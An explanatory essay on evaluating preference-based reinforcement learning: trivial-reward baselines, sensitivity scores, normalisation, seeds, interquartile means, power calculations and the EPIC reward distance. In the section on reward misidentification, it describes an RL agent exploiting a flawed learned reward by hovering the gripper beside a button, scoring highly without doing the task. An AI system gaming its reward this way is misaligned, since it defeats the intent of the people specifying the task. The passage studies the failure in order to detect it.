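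A constant reward can carry information about the task when some episodes end early. A Hopper episode stops when the robot falls. Suppose the reward is 1 at every step and, from the same state, one recording lasts 100 more steps and another lasts 900. The expected return is 500, so the first recording's return is 400 below it and the second's is 400 above. AWR therefore learns to copy the robot that stayed up longer. The published scores fit this explanation. The constant reward did better than a reward of zero on all five Hopper datasets, but on only three of the five HalfCheetah datasets, where episodes have a fixed length.

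Offline algorithms can't try actions that are missing from the data, so many of them are pessimistic, meaning that they assign low value to unfamiliar actions. This also keeps them close to the data. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that pessimism can produce good policies even with zero, random or negated rewards.

Suppose every recording shows a robot walking, and the negated reward is −1 per step for walking and 0 for standing still. Because no recording shows the robot standing still, a pessimistic algorithm might value standing still at −5 per step, and the agent would keep walking. It would also walk with the true reward, so the reward has little effect on behaviour that the choice of recordings has already determined.

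### A score for reward sensitivity

The results of the trivial-reward test fit into one number for each task:

sensitivity = (J_true − J_trivial) / (J_true − J_random)

Here J_true is the average return of agents trained on the true reward, J_trivial is the best average return with any trivial reward, and J_random is the return of a random policy. A sensitivity of 1 means trivial rewards do no better than random behaviour, and 0 means they do as well as the true reward. The score can exceed 1 if the trivial rewards make the agent worse than random, as they did in the medium maze.

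The small maze passes, with a ratio of (104.4 − 56.5) / (104.4 − 49.5), or 0.87. The HalfCheetah data from a partly trained policy fail, with a ratio of (4,096.0 − 3,984.4) / (4,096.0 + 285.8), or 0.03. On those data, a constant reward provides 97% of the improvement over a random policy, so even an excellent reward model can score only slightly higher.

The same paper's comparison of five ways to choose queries shows this effect. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the true reward scores 100, the five methods scored between 44 and 86 in the medium maze. On the HalfCheetah data they scored between 94 and 103, and the constant reward would have scored 97 without any queries.

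The percentage depends on the choice of denominator. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021), an earlier version of the work, divided the gap by the absolute value of the true-reward score alone. On the random HalfCheetah data, the gap is 59.3 and the true-reward score is only 11.0, which gives 539%. The 2023 version gives 20% for the same scores. If every step in a 1,000-step episode had earned 1 more point, the 2021 formula would have given 6% for essentially the same task. Subtracting the random policy's score removes this dependence on where the reward scale starts.

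Shin, Dragan and Brown used a formula close to the sensitivity score above and kept the datasets that lost more than 20%. Five qualified, but only the two mazes and a traffic-merging task did so clearly. The random HalfCheetah dataset lost 19.98%, so it passes only after rounding. The fifth, a kitchen task, is listed with a loss of 25%, although the published scores for the true and zero rewards are both 0.3. They presumably used unrounded scores, which readers can't check.

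No single threshold suits every benchmark, because the gap must be large compared with the variation between runs. A sensitivity of 0.2 may be enough when scores differ by 2% from run to run, but not when they differ by 30%.

#### Two rows from Preference Transformer

Two of the datasets that Kim and colleagues used to test Preference Transformer, their history-based reward model, differ sharply in how well they separate methods. All three reward models learned from the same human labels:

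| Dataset | True reward | Standard model | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, expert and mediocre data | 107.8 | 108.3 | 110.4 | 110.1 |
| Large ant maze, varied routes | 44.4 | 5.9 | 0.0 | 19.6 |

On Walker, all three methods scored within about two points of one another and slightly above the score obtained with the true reward. Either all three learned a good reward, or the data made a good reward unnecessary. Only a run with zero reward and the same offline algorithm could distinguish these explanations. A sufficiently poor reward probably does lower scores on this dataset, since the method of Luu and colleagues reached only 91 with human labels. Still, the Walker scores give no reason to prefer any of the three models. In the ant maze, the methods are up to 20 points apart, and the best is 25 points below the score obtained with the true reward, which also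 leaves room for a better method.

Including such tasks in an average shrinks the differences between methods. Preference Transformer leads the standard model by 13.8 points in the maze but by only 7.8 points in the average of the two rows. Adding more datasets like the Walker one would shrink the lead further without providing new information about either method.

### Datasets built to depend on the reward

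*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* introduces new datasets because of the problem with D4RL. For eight Meta-World tasks, Choi, Jung and colleagues trained three SAC agents on the true reward until their success rate was near 50%, and kept everything the agents experienced. They checked the rate only every 50,000 steps, so it was anywhere from 32% to 78% when training stopped. The recordings range from early failures to competent attempts, and an agent that imitates them all does poorly.

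They also built three datasets of 600 trajectories each, using an expert policy. Only 50 of the trajectories show the expert doing the task in its standard layout. Another 50 have the objects and goals in different places, 100 come from an expert at a different task, 200 are random, and 200 mix expert and random actions equally. They added random noise to every policy.

They then tested the datasets with zero, random and negated rewards, using the offline algorithm IQL and six runs per condition. The table shows success rates on six of the eight tasks, along with two methods that learned from 500 queries to a simulated teacher:

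| Task | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated | Standard model | Listwise method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Close | 93% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 52% |
| Lever Pull | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0% | 51% | 96% |
| Button Press from above | 88% | 12% | 13% | 0% | 10% | 67% |
| Button Press behind a wall | 56% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 79% |
| Sweep Into | 79% | 25% | 23% | 0% | 25% | 49% |
| Drawer Open | 100% | 26% | 22% | 0% | 98% | 99% |

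Assuming that a random policy never succeeds, the sensitivity is 0.69 on Sweep Into, 0.74 on Drawer Open and 0.99 on Box Close. Negating the rewards reduced success almost to zero on every task, so a bad reward does make an agent fail on these datasets. The three Walker, Hopper and humanoid datasets that the team made from DMControl also pass. On Walker, for example, the return was 234 with the best trivial reward and 840 with the true reward.

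The zero-reward column also shows how little some baselines had learned. On Sweep Into and the two button tasks, the standard reward model with 500 labels did no better than an agent with no reward, and 1,000 labels hardly helped. On a dataset with sensitivity near zero, the same reward model could have looked almost perfect.

Part of the failure came from short training. When Choi and colleagues trained the standard model for 5,000 passes through the labels instead of 300, its success rate rose from 10% to 33% on Button Press from above and from almost 0% to 25% on the version with a wall. The listwise method, also trained for 5,000 passes, stayed ahead on six of the eight tasks, though usually by less. This sort of check is worthwhile when a team's method wins on its own new dataset, because the baselines' settings come from other datasets.

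Drawer Open has high sensitivity, but it doesn't separate the two methods because 500 labels are enough for both to succeed almost every time. A useful task must therefore depend on the reward and be hard enough at the chosen query budget. Drawer Open might be useful with 20 or 50 queries.

Whether a task is sensitive to the learned reward depends on the dataset, the algorithm and the trivial reward used for comparison, so the task's name alone doesn't establish it. "Hopper" fails the test with D4RL's recordings and AWR but passes it with Choi and colleagues' recordings and IQL. Recent work, such as *SENIOR* (2025), *TREND* (2025) and the experiments of Luu and colleagues (2026), still draws on the established collections. Adding a zero-reward baseline to any of these papers would require as many training runs as adding another method, but no labels.

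### Constant rewards in online tasks

An online agent has no recordings to imitate, so a reward of zero gives it no reason to prefer one behaviour to another. A nonzero constant reward can still be enough if the agent's behaviour affects the length of the episode. Shin, Dragan and Brown cite the DERAIL benchmark of Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) as having observed that a constant reward of +1 or −1 is often sufficient on standard tasks. At +1 per step, the agent gains by making the episode last, which is the whole task in pole balancing. At −1 per step, it gains by finishing quickly, so it learns to look for the exit of a maze.

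A reward model can learn such a constant by accident. If its average output is positive for reasons unrelated to the labels, the agent learns to stay upright and earns a respectable score, which is then wrongly attributed to reward learning.

B-Pref's fixed-length episodes prevent this, but the learned reward can still get credit for performance it did not produce. PEBBLE has the robot practise reaching unfamiliar states before the first query, and the robot may already earn some true reward from that practice alone.

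Running the whole method with random labels would measure how much the labels contribute. SimTeacher can provide random labels because it answers at random when β is 0, but none of B-Pref's six teachers has this setting. If PEBBLE reached a normalised return of 0.30 with random labels and 0.45 with a noisy teacher, the noisy teacher's labels would have contributed only 0.15.

### Tasks with no true reward

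Preference-based learning is most useful for behaviour that is hard to describe in a reward function, such as a backflip. Without a true reward, researchers can't compute a return, simulate the teacher in the usual way or measure the sensitivity.

Shin, Dragan and Brown made several open-ended tasks that imitation cannot solve. In one, a ball must circle a maze counter-clockwise, but the recordings contain only trips between random points and no complete circuit. One of the authors supplied the labels. In another variant, the ball must reach its goal without entering a forbidden area. The agent learned to do this from 25 queries chosen by disagreement between reward models.

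For CartPole, they recorded 1,000 episodes of random actions and set every episode to 200 steps, which also prevents information from leaking through early endings. The agent had to balance the pole or spin it in a given direction. They measured success by counting the steps on which it did so:

| Behaviour | Steps in the random data | Steps after training |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing | 23 | 111 |
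| Spinning clockwise | 71 | 128 |
| Spinning counter-clockwise | 72 | 190 |

Counting a visible event is a good substitute for a reward, since anyone can check the count. The comparison with the recordings serves as the trivial-reward test, because an imitator would do no better than the first column. The two spinning tasks are mirror images, so the difference between 128 and 190 probably reflects chance in training rather than difficulty. The paper's standard errors, 0.1 and 1.4 steps, don't capture this because they appear to describe variation between episodes of one trained agent, not between agents.

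The same team asked six people to teach the circling behaviour and a goal in the medium maze. All six succeeded with the circling. For the maze goal, which has a true reward, the best way of choosing queries scored 122.6, compared with 134.6 for the true reward. Including one task with a true reward in a human study is useful because it tests the participants and the interface before anyone has to rely on judgement alone.

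Successful backflips are harder to count because form matters as well as rotation. The *RIME* experiment checked its students' labels against a hand-written reference reward, but preferences were meant to avoid the need to write one. Human judges are a better test if they didn't train the agents and don't know which method produced each clip. They should compare several agents from each method, since a single impressive backflip may come from a lucky run.

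### Reward models that learn the wrong feature

Even on a task that depends strongly on the reward, a serious flaw in the reward model can go unnoticed. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2023) studies reward models that predict held-out preferences almost perfectly but lead to poor behaviour when an agent maximises them. Noisy labels, missing state information and irrelevant features that happen to correlate with success all made this failure more likely.

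Suppose the gripper is low in every successful clip of Button Press because the button is low. A reward model that uses only the gripper's height might predict 97% of the labels correctly. An agent that maximises this model's output can lower the gripper to the table beside the button and stay there, getting a high predicted reward without pressing the button. Later queries could correct the model in online training, but the error remains if training is offline. Accuracy on held-out pairs is therefore a poor way to score reward models, since those pairs come from the same recordings as the training pairs.

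Lee and colleagues checked the learned reward more directly by plotting it against the true reward over episodes from trained PEBBLE agents. With the error-free teacher, they found the two reasonably well aligned on the tasks they tested. This check can reveal a wrong feature that the agent has already exploited, but not one that would mislead a different agent or the same agent from a different starting position.

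Researchers can test for such errors by deliberately adding a distracting feature. In Button Press, a light on the table could be on in most of the successful training clips but switch on and off at random during testing. If the agent's success rate falls when the light is random, the reward model had relied on it. The simulated teacher never uses the light, so its labels stay correct and can't have caused the drop.

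A second test is to freeze the reward model and train a new agent on it from scratch. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Duan and colleagues, 2023) showed that a learned reward can fail for a new agent even if it worked for the agent trained alongside it. Moving the button or making Walker's legs heavier for the new agent would also address the gap that Lee and colleagues acknowledge in B-Pref. The new agent needs to be compared with one trained on the true reward under the same changes, because a heavier robot may walk less well with any reward.

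## Scores, random seeds and statistical comparison

After choosing the tasks, teachers and budgets, researchers must still score each training run and complete enough runs to tell two methods apart.

### Normalised return and its denominator

Lee and colleagues define B-Pref's score for the walking tasks as

normalised return = average true return with preferences / average true return with the true reward

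A score of 1 means that the agent did as well with labels as it would have done with the reward function.

When two methods use different reinforcement learning algorithms, the result depends on whose true-reward agent supplies the denominator. In the invented example from the first section, PPO reaches 400 on the true reward and SAC reaches 900, while the preference-based methods built on them reach 380 and 810:

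| Denominator | PPO-based method | SAC-based method |
|---|---|---|
| Each method's own algorithm | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| SAC for both | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Highest possible return (1,000) | 0.38 | 0.81 |

The B-Pref paper does not explicitly state which baseline's return it uses to normalise each method's return. Lee and colleagues trained both SAC and PPO on the true reward and say they normalised returns to compare across algorithms, so they probably divided PEBBLE's return by SAC's and PrefPPO's by PPO's. Their appendix also plots the unnormalised returns, so readers can check whether a method's lead depends on the choice of baseline.

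A trained baseline's score is an average of a few noisy runs. If SAC's measured return is 5% too low, every score divided by it is about 5% too high. Methods divided by the same SAC return keep their order, but methods divided by separate estimates can swap places. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) re-analysed DMControl results after dividing every return by the maximum of 1,000, which has no sampling error. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, they found that dividing by PPO's score made the average depend heavily on a small fraction of the games. This can happen when the baseline is weak on some games. If PPO gets 50 on a game and a method gets 200, that game adds a score of 4 to the average.

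The ratio is misleading when returns are negative. If the true-reward agent gets −200 and the preference-trained agent gets −400, the ratio is 2, and the worse agent appears to be twice as good. Subtracting a random policy's return from both returns before dividing avoids this. If a random policy gets −1,000, the score is (−400 + 1,000) / (−200 + 1,000), or 0.75.

Success rate, the share of test episodes in which the agent completes the task, needs no normalization and means the same thing for every algorithm. But it doesn't reflect how close a failed attempt came or how long a successful one took. *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (2026) argues that losing this information makes benchmarks saturate early, as Button Press did when three methods all reached 100%. *PAWS* (2026) gives both success rates and returns for preference-based methods on Meta-World, and reports that the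 methods rank in largely the same order on either measure. However, three methods in its table of returns have identical averages and spreads on Button Press and Door Open, which looks like a copying error, so the similar rankings are weak evidence that the choice of measure doesn't matter.

#### When to take the score

Papers also differ in which point of training they score. If an agent has stopped improving at a true success rate of 70%, and 20 successive measurements scatter around that value with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest of the 20 will be about 75.6 on average. Agarwal and colleagues found a case of this problem on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games. CURL appeared to beat an older method, DER, but CURL's score came from a protocol that involved taking a maximum. Under the same protocol, DER scored far above CURL.

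*Similarity as Reward Alignment* compromises by averaging the last eight evaluations (80 episodes in all), averaging again over eight seeds, and reporting the highest point of the resulting curve. In the example above, this would reduce the inflation to less than 2 points. But finding the highest point still requires the true reward, which a user without a reward function doesn't have. Scoring the agent at a step fixed in advance avoids the problem altogether.

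### Where the variation comes from

A random seed starts the sequence of random numbers that a program uses. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), whose method also learns from preferences, the seed determines the starting weights of the policy and the reward model, the randomness of the environment, the trajectories in the queries and the teacher's sampled answers. Other sources of variation listed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) are exploration, the order in which the program draws from the replay buffer, and small differences in how graphics processors carry out the same calculation.

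Two methods can share some of these sources but not others:

| Source | Can two methods share it? |
|---|---|
| Reward model's starting weights | Yes, if the networks have the same shape |
| Policy's starting weights | Only with the same policy network |
| Starting states of episodes | Yes |
| Exploration | Only until the agents start to behave differently |
| Pairs in the queries | Offline, with a fixed set of pairs, but not online |
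| Teacher's random errors | Offline, label by label; online, only the random numbers |
| Processor differences | Not reliably |

In B-Pref, PEBBLE and PrefPPO use the same kind of reward model, so they could start from the same reward-model weights, but their policy networks on the walking tasks differ in size. The Mistake teacher could flip the answer to the 37th query for both methods, but by then each method's queries compare its own agent's behaviour. The flipped answer might concern a near-tie for one method and a comparison between walking and falling for the other.

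Using the same random seeds for two methods makes the comparison more precise if it makes their scores rise and fall together. If each method's scores have a standard deviation of 100 and the two are uncorrelated, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 141. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs that share a seed, it drops to 100, and the experiment needs half as many runs for the same precision. Online agents diverge quickly even with a shared seed, so the correlation may be close to zero, and researchers should measure it before planning on fewer runs.

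Methods can share seeds within each run, but the seeds must change from run to run. Agarwal and colleagues point out that results for one fixed set of seeds don't show how a method would perform with others, and that a fixed set may favour some algorithms.

#### Noise in the test itself

Some of the variation in scores comes from testing the finished agent, and this part is easy to reduce with more test episodes. Suppose a method's true success rate averages 50% and varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 15 points. Testing each agent for 10 episodes adds noise of about 16 points, for a total standard deviation of about 22. With 100 episodes, the total falls to about 16. The extra episodes cut the variance almost in half and need no labels. Estimating the average score as precisely without them would take nearly twice as many training runs.

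*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) separated these sources in 60 training runs on a small grid world by testing each saved agent three more times. About ten pairs of runs with shared seeds were enough to detect a 10-point gap in final success. A yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had learned the task needed about a hundred pairs, because 76% of the variation in that verdict came from the test. The number of queries a method needs to reach 80% success also depends on crossing a threshold, so it is better read from a curve averaged over runs than from single checkpoints.

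### Summarising ten runs

B-Pref reports the interquartile mean (IQM) across ten runs. The IQM drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Agarwal and colleagues recommend it because a few extreme scores can't dominate the result.

Suppose the ten runs of method A have normalised returns of 0.05, 0.62, 0.70, 0.74, 0.78, 0.80, 0.83, 0.86, 0.91 and 0.94. A quarter of ten is 2.5, which the usual rule rounds down to 2. The program drops 0.05, 0.62, 0.91 and 0.94, and the other six average 4.71 / 6, or 0.785. Method B gets 0.76 in every run:

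| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.723 | 0.760 |
| Median | 0.790 | 0.760 |
| IQM | 0.785 | 0.760 |
| Optimality gap (lower is better) | 0.277 | 0.240 |

The optimality gap is the average amount by which runs fall short of a target, here 1, with no credit for exceeding it. It includes the failed run, so B has the smaller gap, just as it has the higher mean. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the probability of improvement, which is the chance that a random run of A beats a random run of B on the same task, averaged over tasks. Here it is 60%, because six of A's runs score above 0.76. It does not depend on how large the wins and losses are.

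The choice between A and B depends on whether a bad run can be replaced. A is better for a researcher who can train ten agents and keep the best. Someone using an expert's time to teach a robot online may get only one attempt, because a second would need new labels, so B is safer.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that the IQM can hide this kind of failure. In its experiments, DQN, a standard algorithm for simple games, had rare but disastrous failures in nearly every environment, including a lunar lander that flew off into space. With ten runs, two can fail completely without changing the IQM. The paper considers the IQM most useful across tasks when some are trivial and others nearly impossible. B-Pref applies it to the runs of a single task, so the IQM removes unlucky agents instead of unsuitable tasks.

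Pooling B-Pref's four tasks wouldn't solve the problem. If a method scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0 on the four tasks, with no variation between runs, the pooled IQM is 0.75. It would still be 0.75 if the method scored 0.6 on the last task. With so few tasks, a paper should report each task's scores separately and give the share of runs that failed.

#### Intervals from resampling

B-Pref computes its 95% intervals with a stratified bootstrap, which resamples each task separately so that every task keeps its share of the scores. It draws ten scores at random with replacement from the ten observed on each task and computes the IQM of the combined set. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the IQMs.

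Agarwal and colleagues checked this procedure using 200 runs of one algorithm and found that the intervals were reliable from about ten runs per task but too narrow with three. But their check pooled 26 games, so ten runs per game gave 260 scores. Each of B-Pref's intervals covers one task and has only ten scores to resample. Stratifying has no effect with one task, and the finding that ten runs are enough doesn't apply.

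A bootstrap also can't reproduce a failure that the sample doesn't contain. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* describes a task on which about 5% of DQN runs failed badly. Ten runs will miss these failures entirely 60% of the time, and the estimated average is then too high and the interval too narrow. On that task, accurate bootstrap intervals required about 20 runs, and a good estimate of the average required 30.

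A paper that compares two methods should report an interval for the difference between their average scores. Readers often check whether the methods' separate intervals overlap, but this can miss a real difference. If two averages are 35 apart and each has a standard error of 10, their 95% intervals overlap slightly, yet the 95% interval for the difference runs from 7 to 63, which excludes zero.

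### A difference of 132 with five runs

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* reports that, with 10% of labels wrong, RIME's final return on Quadruped was 575 ± 270 under uniform noise and 443 ± 134 when the errors fell on similar segments (mean ± standard deviation over five runs). The gap of 132 looks substantial because it is nearly a quarter of the larger return.

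The standard error of the difference is

√(270² / 5 + 134² / 5) = about 135

so the difference is slightly smaller than its own standard error. With so few runs, the 95% interval extends about 2.5 standard errors each way, from −200 to 464. The data are compatible with similarity noise being much harder than uniform noise, or a good deal easier.

To plan a better experiment, researchers choose the chance of a false alarm if there is no difference, usually 5%, and the chance of detecting a real one, the power, usually 80%. The number of runs per condition is then roughly

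n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s₁² + s₂²) / Δ²

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations and Δ is the difference to detect. For Quadruped this gives 7.85 × (270² + 134²) / 132², or about 41 runs per condition instead of five. The paper's DMControl experiments with RIME have 108 combinations of task, noise type and noise rate, so 41 runs each would take 4,428 runs instead of 540.

If the true difference were 132, a test with five runs per condition would detect it less than one time in six. The observed difference would have to exceed roughly 330, two and a half times the true difference, to be statistically significant. Significant differences from small experiments therefore tend to be overestimates.

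The figure of 41 is also a rough guide, because five runs give a poor estimate of the spread. The number needed would fall to 15 if the true standard deviations were 40% smaller and rise to about 165 if they were twice as large. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends estimating the spread from a pilot of about ten seeds, then calculating the number of runs needed to detect the smallest improvement that would matter. This is better than planning around the gap found in the pilot, which may be due to chance. If the smallest improvement that matters on Quadruped is 100, the calculation gives 71 runs.

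#### How many seeds are enough

The number of seeds a comparison needs grows with the square of the ratio between the spread across seeds and the difference to be detected. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, measured a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds. With that spread, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per method, a 3-point gain 44 and a 2-point gain 99.

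The same formula shows what a given number of runs can detect. Assuming equal spread in both methods, the smallest difference with 80% power is:

| Runs per method | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 0.9 |
| 40 | 0.6 |

These values are slightly optimistic for the smallest samples. B-Pref's ten runs are a reasonable minimum for large effects, such as PEBBLE's lead over PrefPPO on the robot-arm tasks. If normalised returns have a standard deviation of 0.15 between runs, ten runs are enough to reliably detect a gap of 0.19 but not one of 0.05.

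Agarwal and colleagues recommend intervals over a verdict of "significant" or "not significant", which readers easily misinterpret. A wide interval around zero doesn't prove two methods are equal, and with enough runs even a trivial difference becomes significant. The power calculation is still useful for deciding how many runs to do. Agarwal and colleagues also found that, on DMControl, most of the re-analysed algorithms did not consistently rank above those they were claimed to improve on.

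### 720 runs per method

The number of runs a preference-learning benchmark needs for each method is the product of its numbers of tasks, teachers, query budgets and repeated runs. Four tasks, six teachers, three budgets and ten repeated runs require 4 × 6 × 3 × 10 = 720 runs. (B-Pref lists three budgets for the walking tasks but two for the robot-arm tasks, which would make 600 runs with two tasks of each kind.) If a run takes five hours on one processor, 720 runs take 150 days, and comparing two methods takes 300 days.

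Comparing two methods in each of the 72 cells (combinations of task, teacher and budget) also gives 72 chances to find a difference that isn't there. If the methods are equally good and each cell has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 3.6 cells will show a significant difference on average. If the cells are also independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 97%. Picking out the best cell after seeing the results makes the problem worse. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.15 and each method has ten runs per cell, either method will lead by about 0.16 in its most favourable cell by luck alone.

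The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the 5% level by the number of comparisons. At 0.05 / 72, each cell needs about 2.3 times as many runs to keep the same power. Holm's method, which is less strict, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 72, the next with 0.05 / 71 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Researchers can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported differences that are false. This suits a broad search for conditions worth studying further, where a few false leads do little harm.

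Intervals corrected for multiple comparisons do not suit B-Pref's bootstrap. With 72 cells, each end of a Bonferroni interval depends on the most extreme 0.035% of resampled values, or three or four out of 10,000. Because these values are resampled from only ten original scores, their extremes are almost useless for predicting the result of an eleventh run.

Averaging over cells gives a much more precise comparison from the same runs. In the example with a spread of 0.15, the difference between two methods has a standard error of 0.067 in one cell but only 0.008 when averaged over all 72. But an average can hide opposite effects, such as when a method wins with accurate labels and loses with wrong ones. A study could therefore name two main comparisons in advance: one averaged over the teachers whose labels are never wrong, and one over the teachers who can prefer the worse segment. The main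 claims then don't depend on individual cells, which can be used to decide what to investigate next.

#### Cutting the grid fairly

Most groups can't do 720 runs per method, so they can choose a smaller set before seeing any results. One option is to test Oracle and Mistake at all three budgets and the other four teachers only at the middle one. This leaves ten teacher-budget combinations per task, or 40 cells and 400 runs. The study can still show whether a method's tolerance of wrong labels depends on the budget, but only for the Mistake teacher.

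Another option is to give each pair of task and teacher a single budget, rotating the budgets so that each appears equally often. This takes 24 cells and 240 runs. It estimates the average effect of each component, but it can't show whether a particular teacher matters more at a particular budget. That would be a serious limitation for a paper about saving queries, since SURF helped on Walker mainly at small budgets and did badly with noisy labels.

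Researchers may also want to drop cells in which every method succeeds or every method fails. They can do this fairly by running a pilot with separate seeds and an existing baseline, such as PEBBLE, without looking at their own method's results. Reveron-Fonseca went further and fixed the plan and the analysis before testing the agents on a sealed set of new maps, which he opened once. Researchers should publish the scores from every cell they ran, including any they left out of the main table.

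### Judging the reward model directly

All of these scores measure the agent, so a low score could come from either the reward model or the reinforcement learning algorithm. Even a high score doesn't prove that the reward model is right. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three places, A, B and C, where the user prefers A to B and B to C. A reward model that ranks them A, C, B still sends the agent to A. If something later blocks the way to A, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred place.

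#### Accuracy on held-out preferences

Measuring the share of held-out pairs that a reward model ranks correctly is the direct test that takes the least compute, since it doesn't require training a new agent. In a simulation, researchers should compare the model's rankings with those given by the true reward, because if 10% of the held-out labels are wrong, a perfect model agrees with only 90% of them.

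Accuracy doesn't measure how much better one segment is than another. Suppose three segments have true rewards of 10, 20 and 40, and a model predicts 10, 20 and 21. The model ranks every pair correctly. But an episode made of the first and third segments has a true reward of 50 and a predicted reward of 31, while an episode that uses the second segment twice has a true and predicted reward of 40. An agent that follows the model would therefore choose the worse episode.

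Accuracy also depends on which pairs are in the test. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), a study of language models, notes that accuracy can mislead when the test pairs differ substantially from what the current policy produces. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), reward models with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters predicted preferences about equally well, but the larger one had a notable advantage when used to train language models. For robots, accuracy on random pairs can be high because most of the pairs are easy to judge, such as a fall compared with a good stride.

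#### EPIC

When the true reward is available, researchers can compare the learned reward function with it directly. However, reward functions with very different values can describe the same task. Doubling every reward does not change which behaviour is best, and neither does adding a shaping bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ gives each state a fixed value. The bonuses along a path cancel except at its ends. The EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) of Gleave and colleagues removes these differences.

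The first step converts each reward function into a standard form:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where a is the action taken, and the average is over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. If shaping raises the reward for leaving a state, the second term in the brackets subtracts the same amount, and the first does the corresponding job for arriving. The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of transitions:

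EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The EPIC distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.22 for a correlation of 0.9 and 1 for exact opposites. It ignores differences in scale, so it suits PEBBLE, whose reward model has a bounded output on a different scale from the true reward. EPIC could measure the match that Lee and colleagues judged by eye.

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a maze where a point moves around a wall to reach a goal. Some of their results are below, with returns averaged over nine seeds:

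| Reward function | EPIC, random movement | EPIC, mixed movement | Return of a new agent | Return with the wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned by AIRL | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

AIRL learns a reward from demonstrations while training a policy. That policy did well, with a return of −5.4, but a new agent trained on the finished reward failed. McKinney and colleagues needed a new training run to find the same kind of failure, which EPIC can reveal without one.

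Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to defeat such measures. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one distant spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Random movement rarely reaches that spot, so on data collected that way, Mirage looked better than the reward learned from preferences. Data that mixed random and expert movement revealed the flaw. A benchmark that reports EPIC should therefore use one broad set of transitions for all methods. If each method used its own agent's experience, the distances wouldn't be comparable, and an agent that never left a narrow path could make a bad reward model look good.

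Another difficulty is that the standard form combines states at random, so it evaluates the reward model on transitions that may be physically impossible. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward can be inaccurate on such transitions because its training data contained nothing similar. EPIC also ignores added constants, although in the earlier corridor example a constant kept the robot from ever reaching the exit. EPIC won't reveal this problem if the sample contains only steps from before the end of an episode.

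A small EPIC distance mathematically limits how much return an agent can lose by following the learned reward, but the limit is too loose to be much use in practice. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of 1 or −1 at each step, the limit exceeds the largest possible loss once the distance passes 0.125, even with the best possible sample. The evidence that EPIC predicts performance comes mainly from experiments like the maze, which is far simpler than Quadruped.

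EPIC is fast enough to compute for every run, since a rough version took Gleave and colleagues 17 seconds on a simple task. It is most informative when reported alongside the return. Suppose a PEBBLE agent reaches a normalised return of 0.4 on Quadruped, while its reward model has an EPIC distance of 0.05 and ranks 95% of held-out pairs correctly. The final reward model may be good, and the agent may have learned poor behaviour from earlier versions of it. Training a new SAC agent on the frozen reward model would test this. If the new agent reaches 0.9, more labels are unlikely to help much, and the way the agent learns from a changing reward needs to be improved instead.
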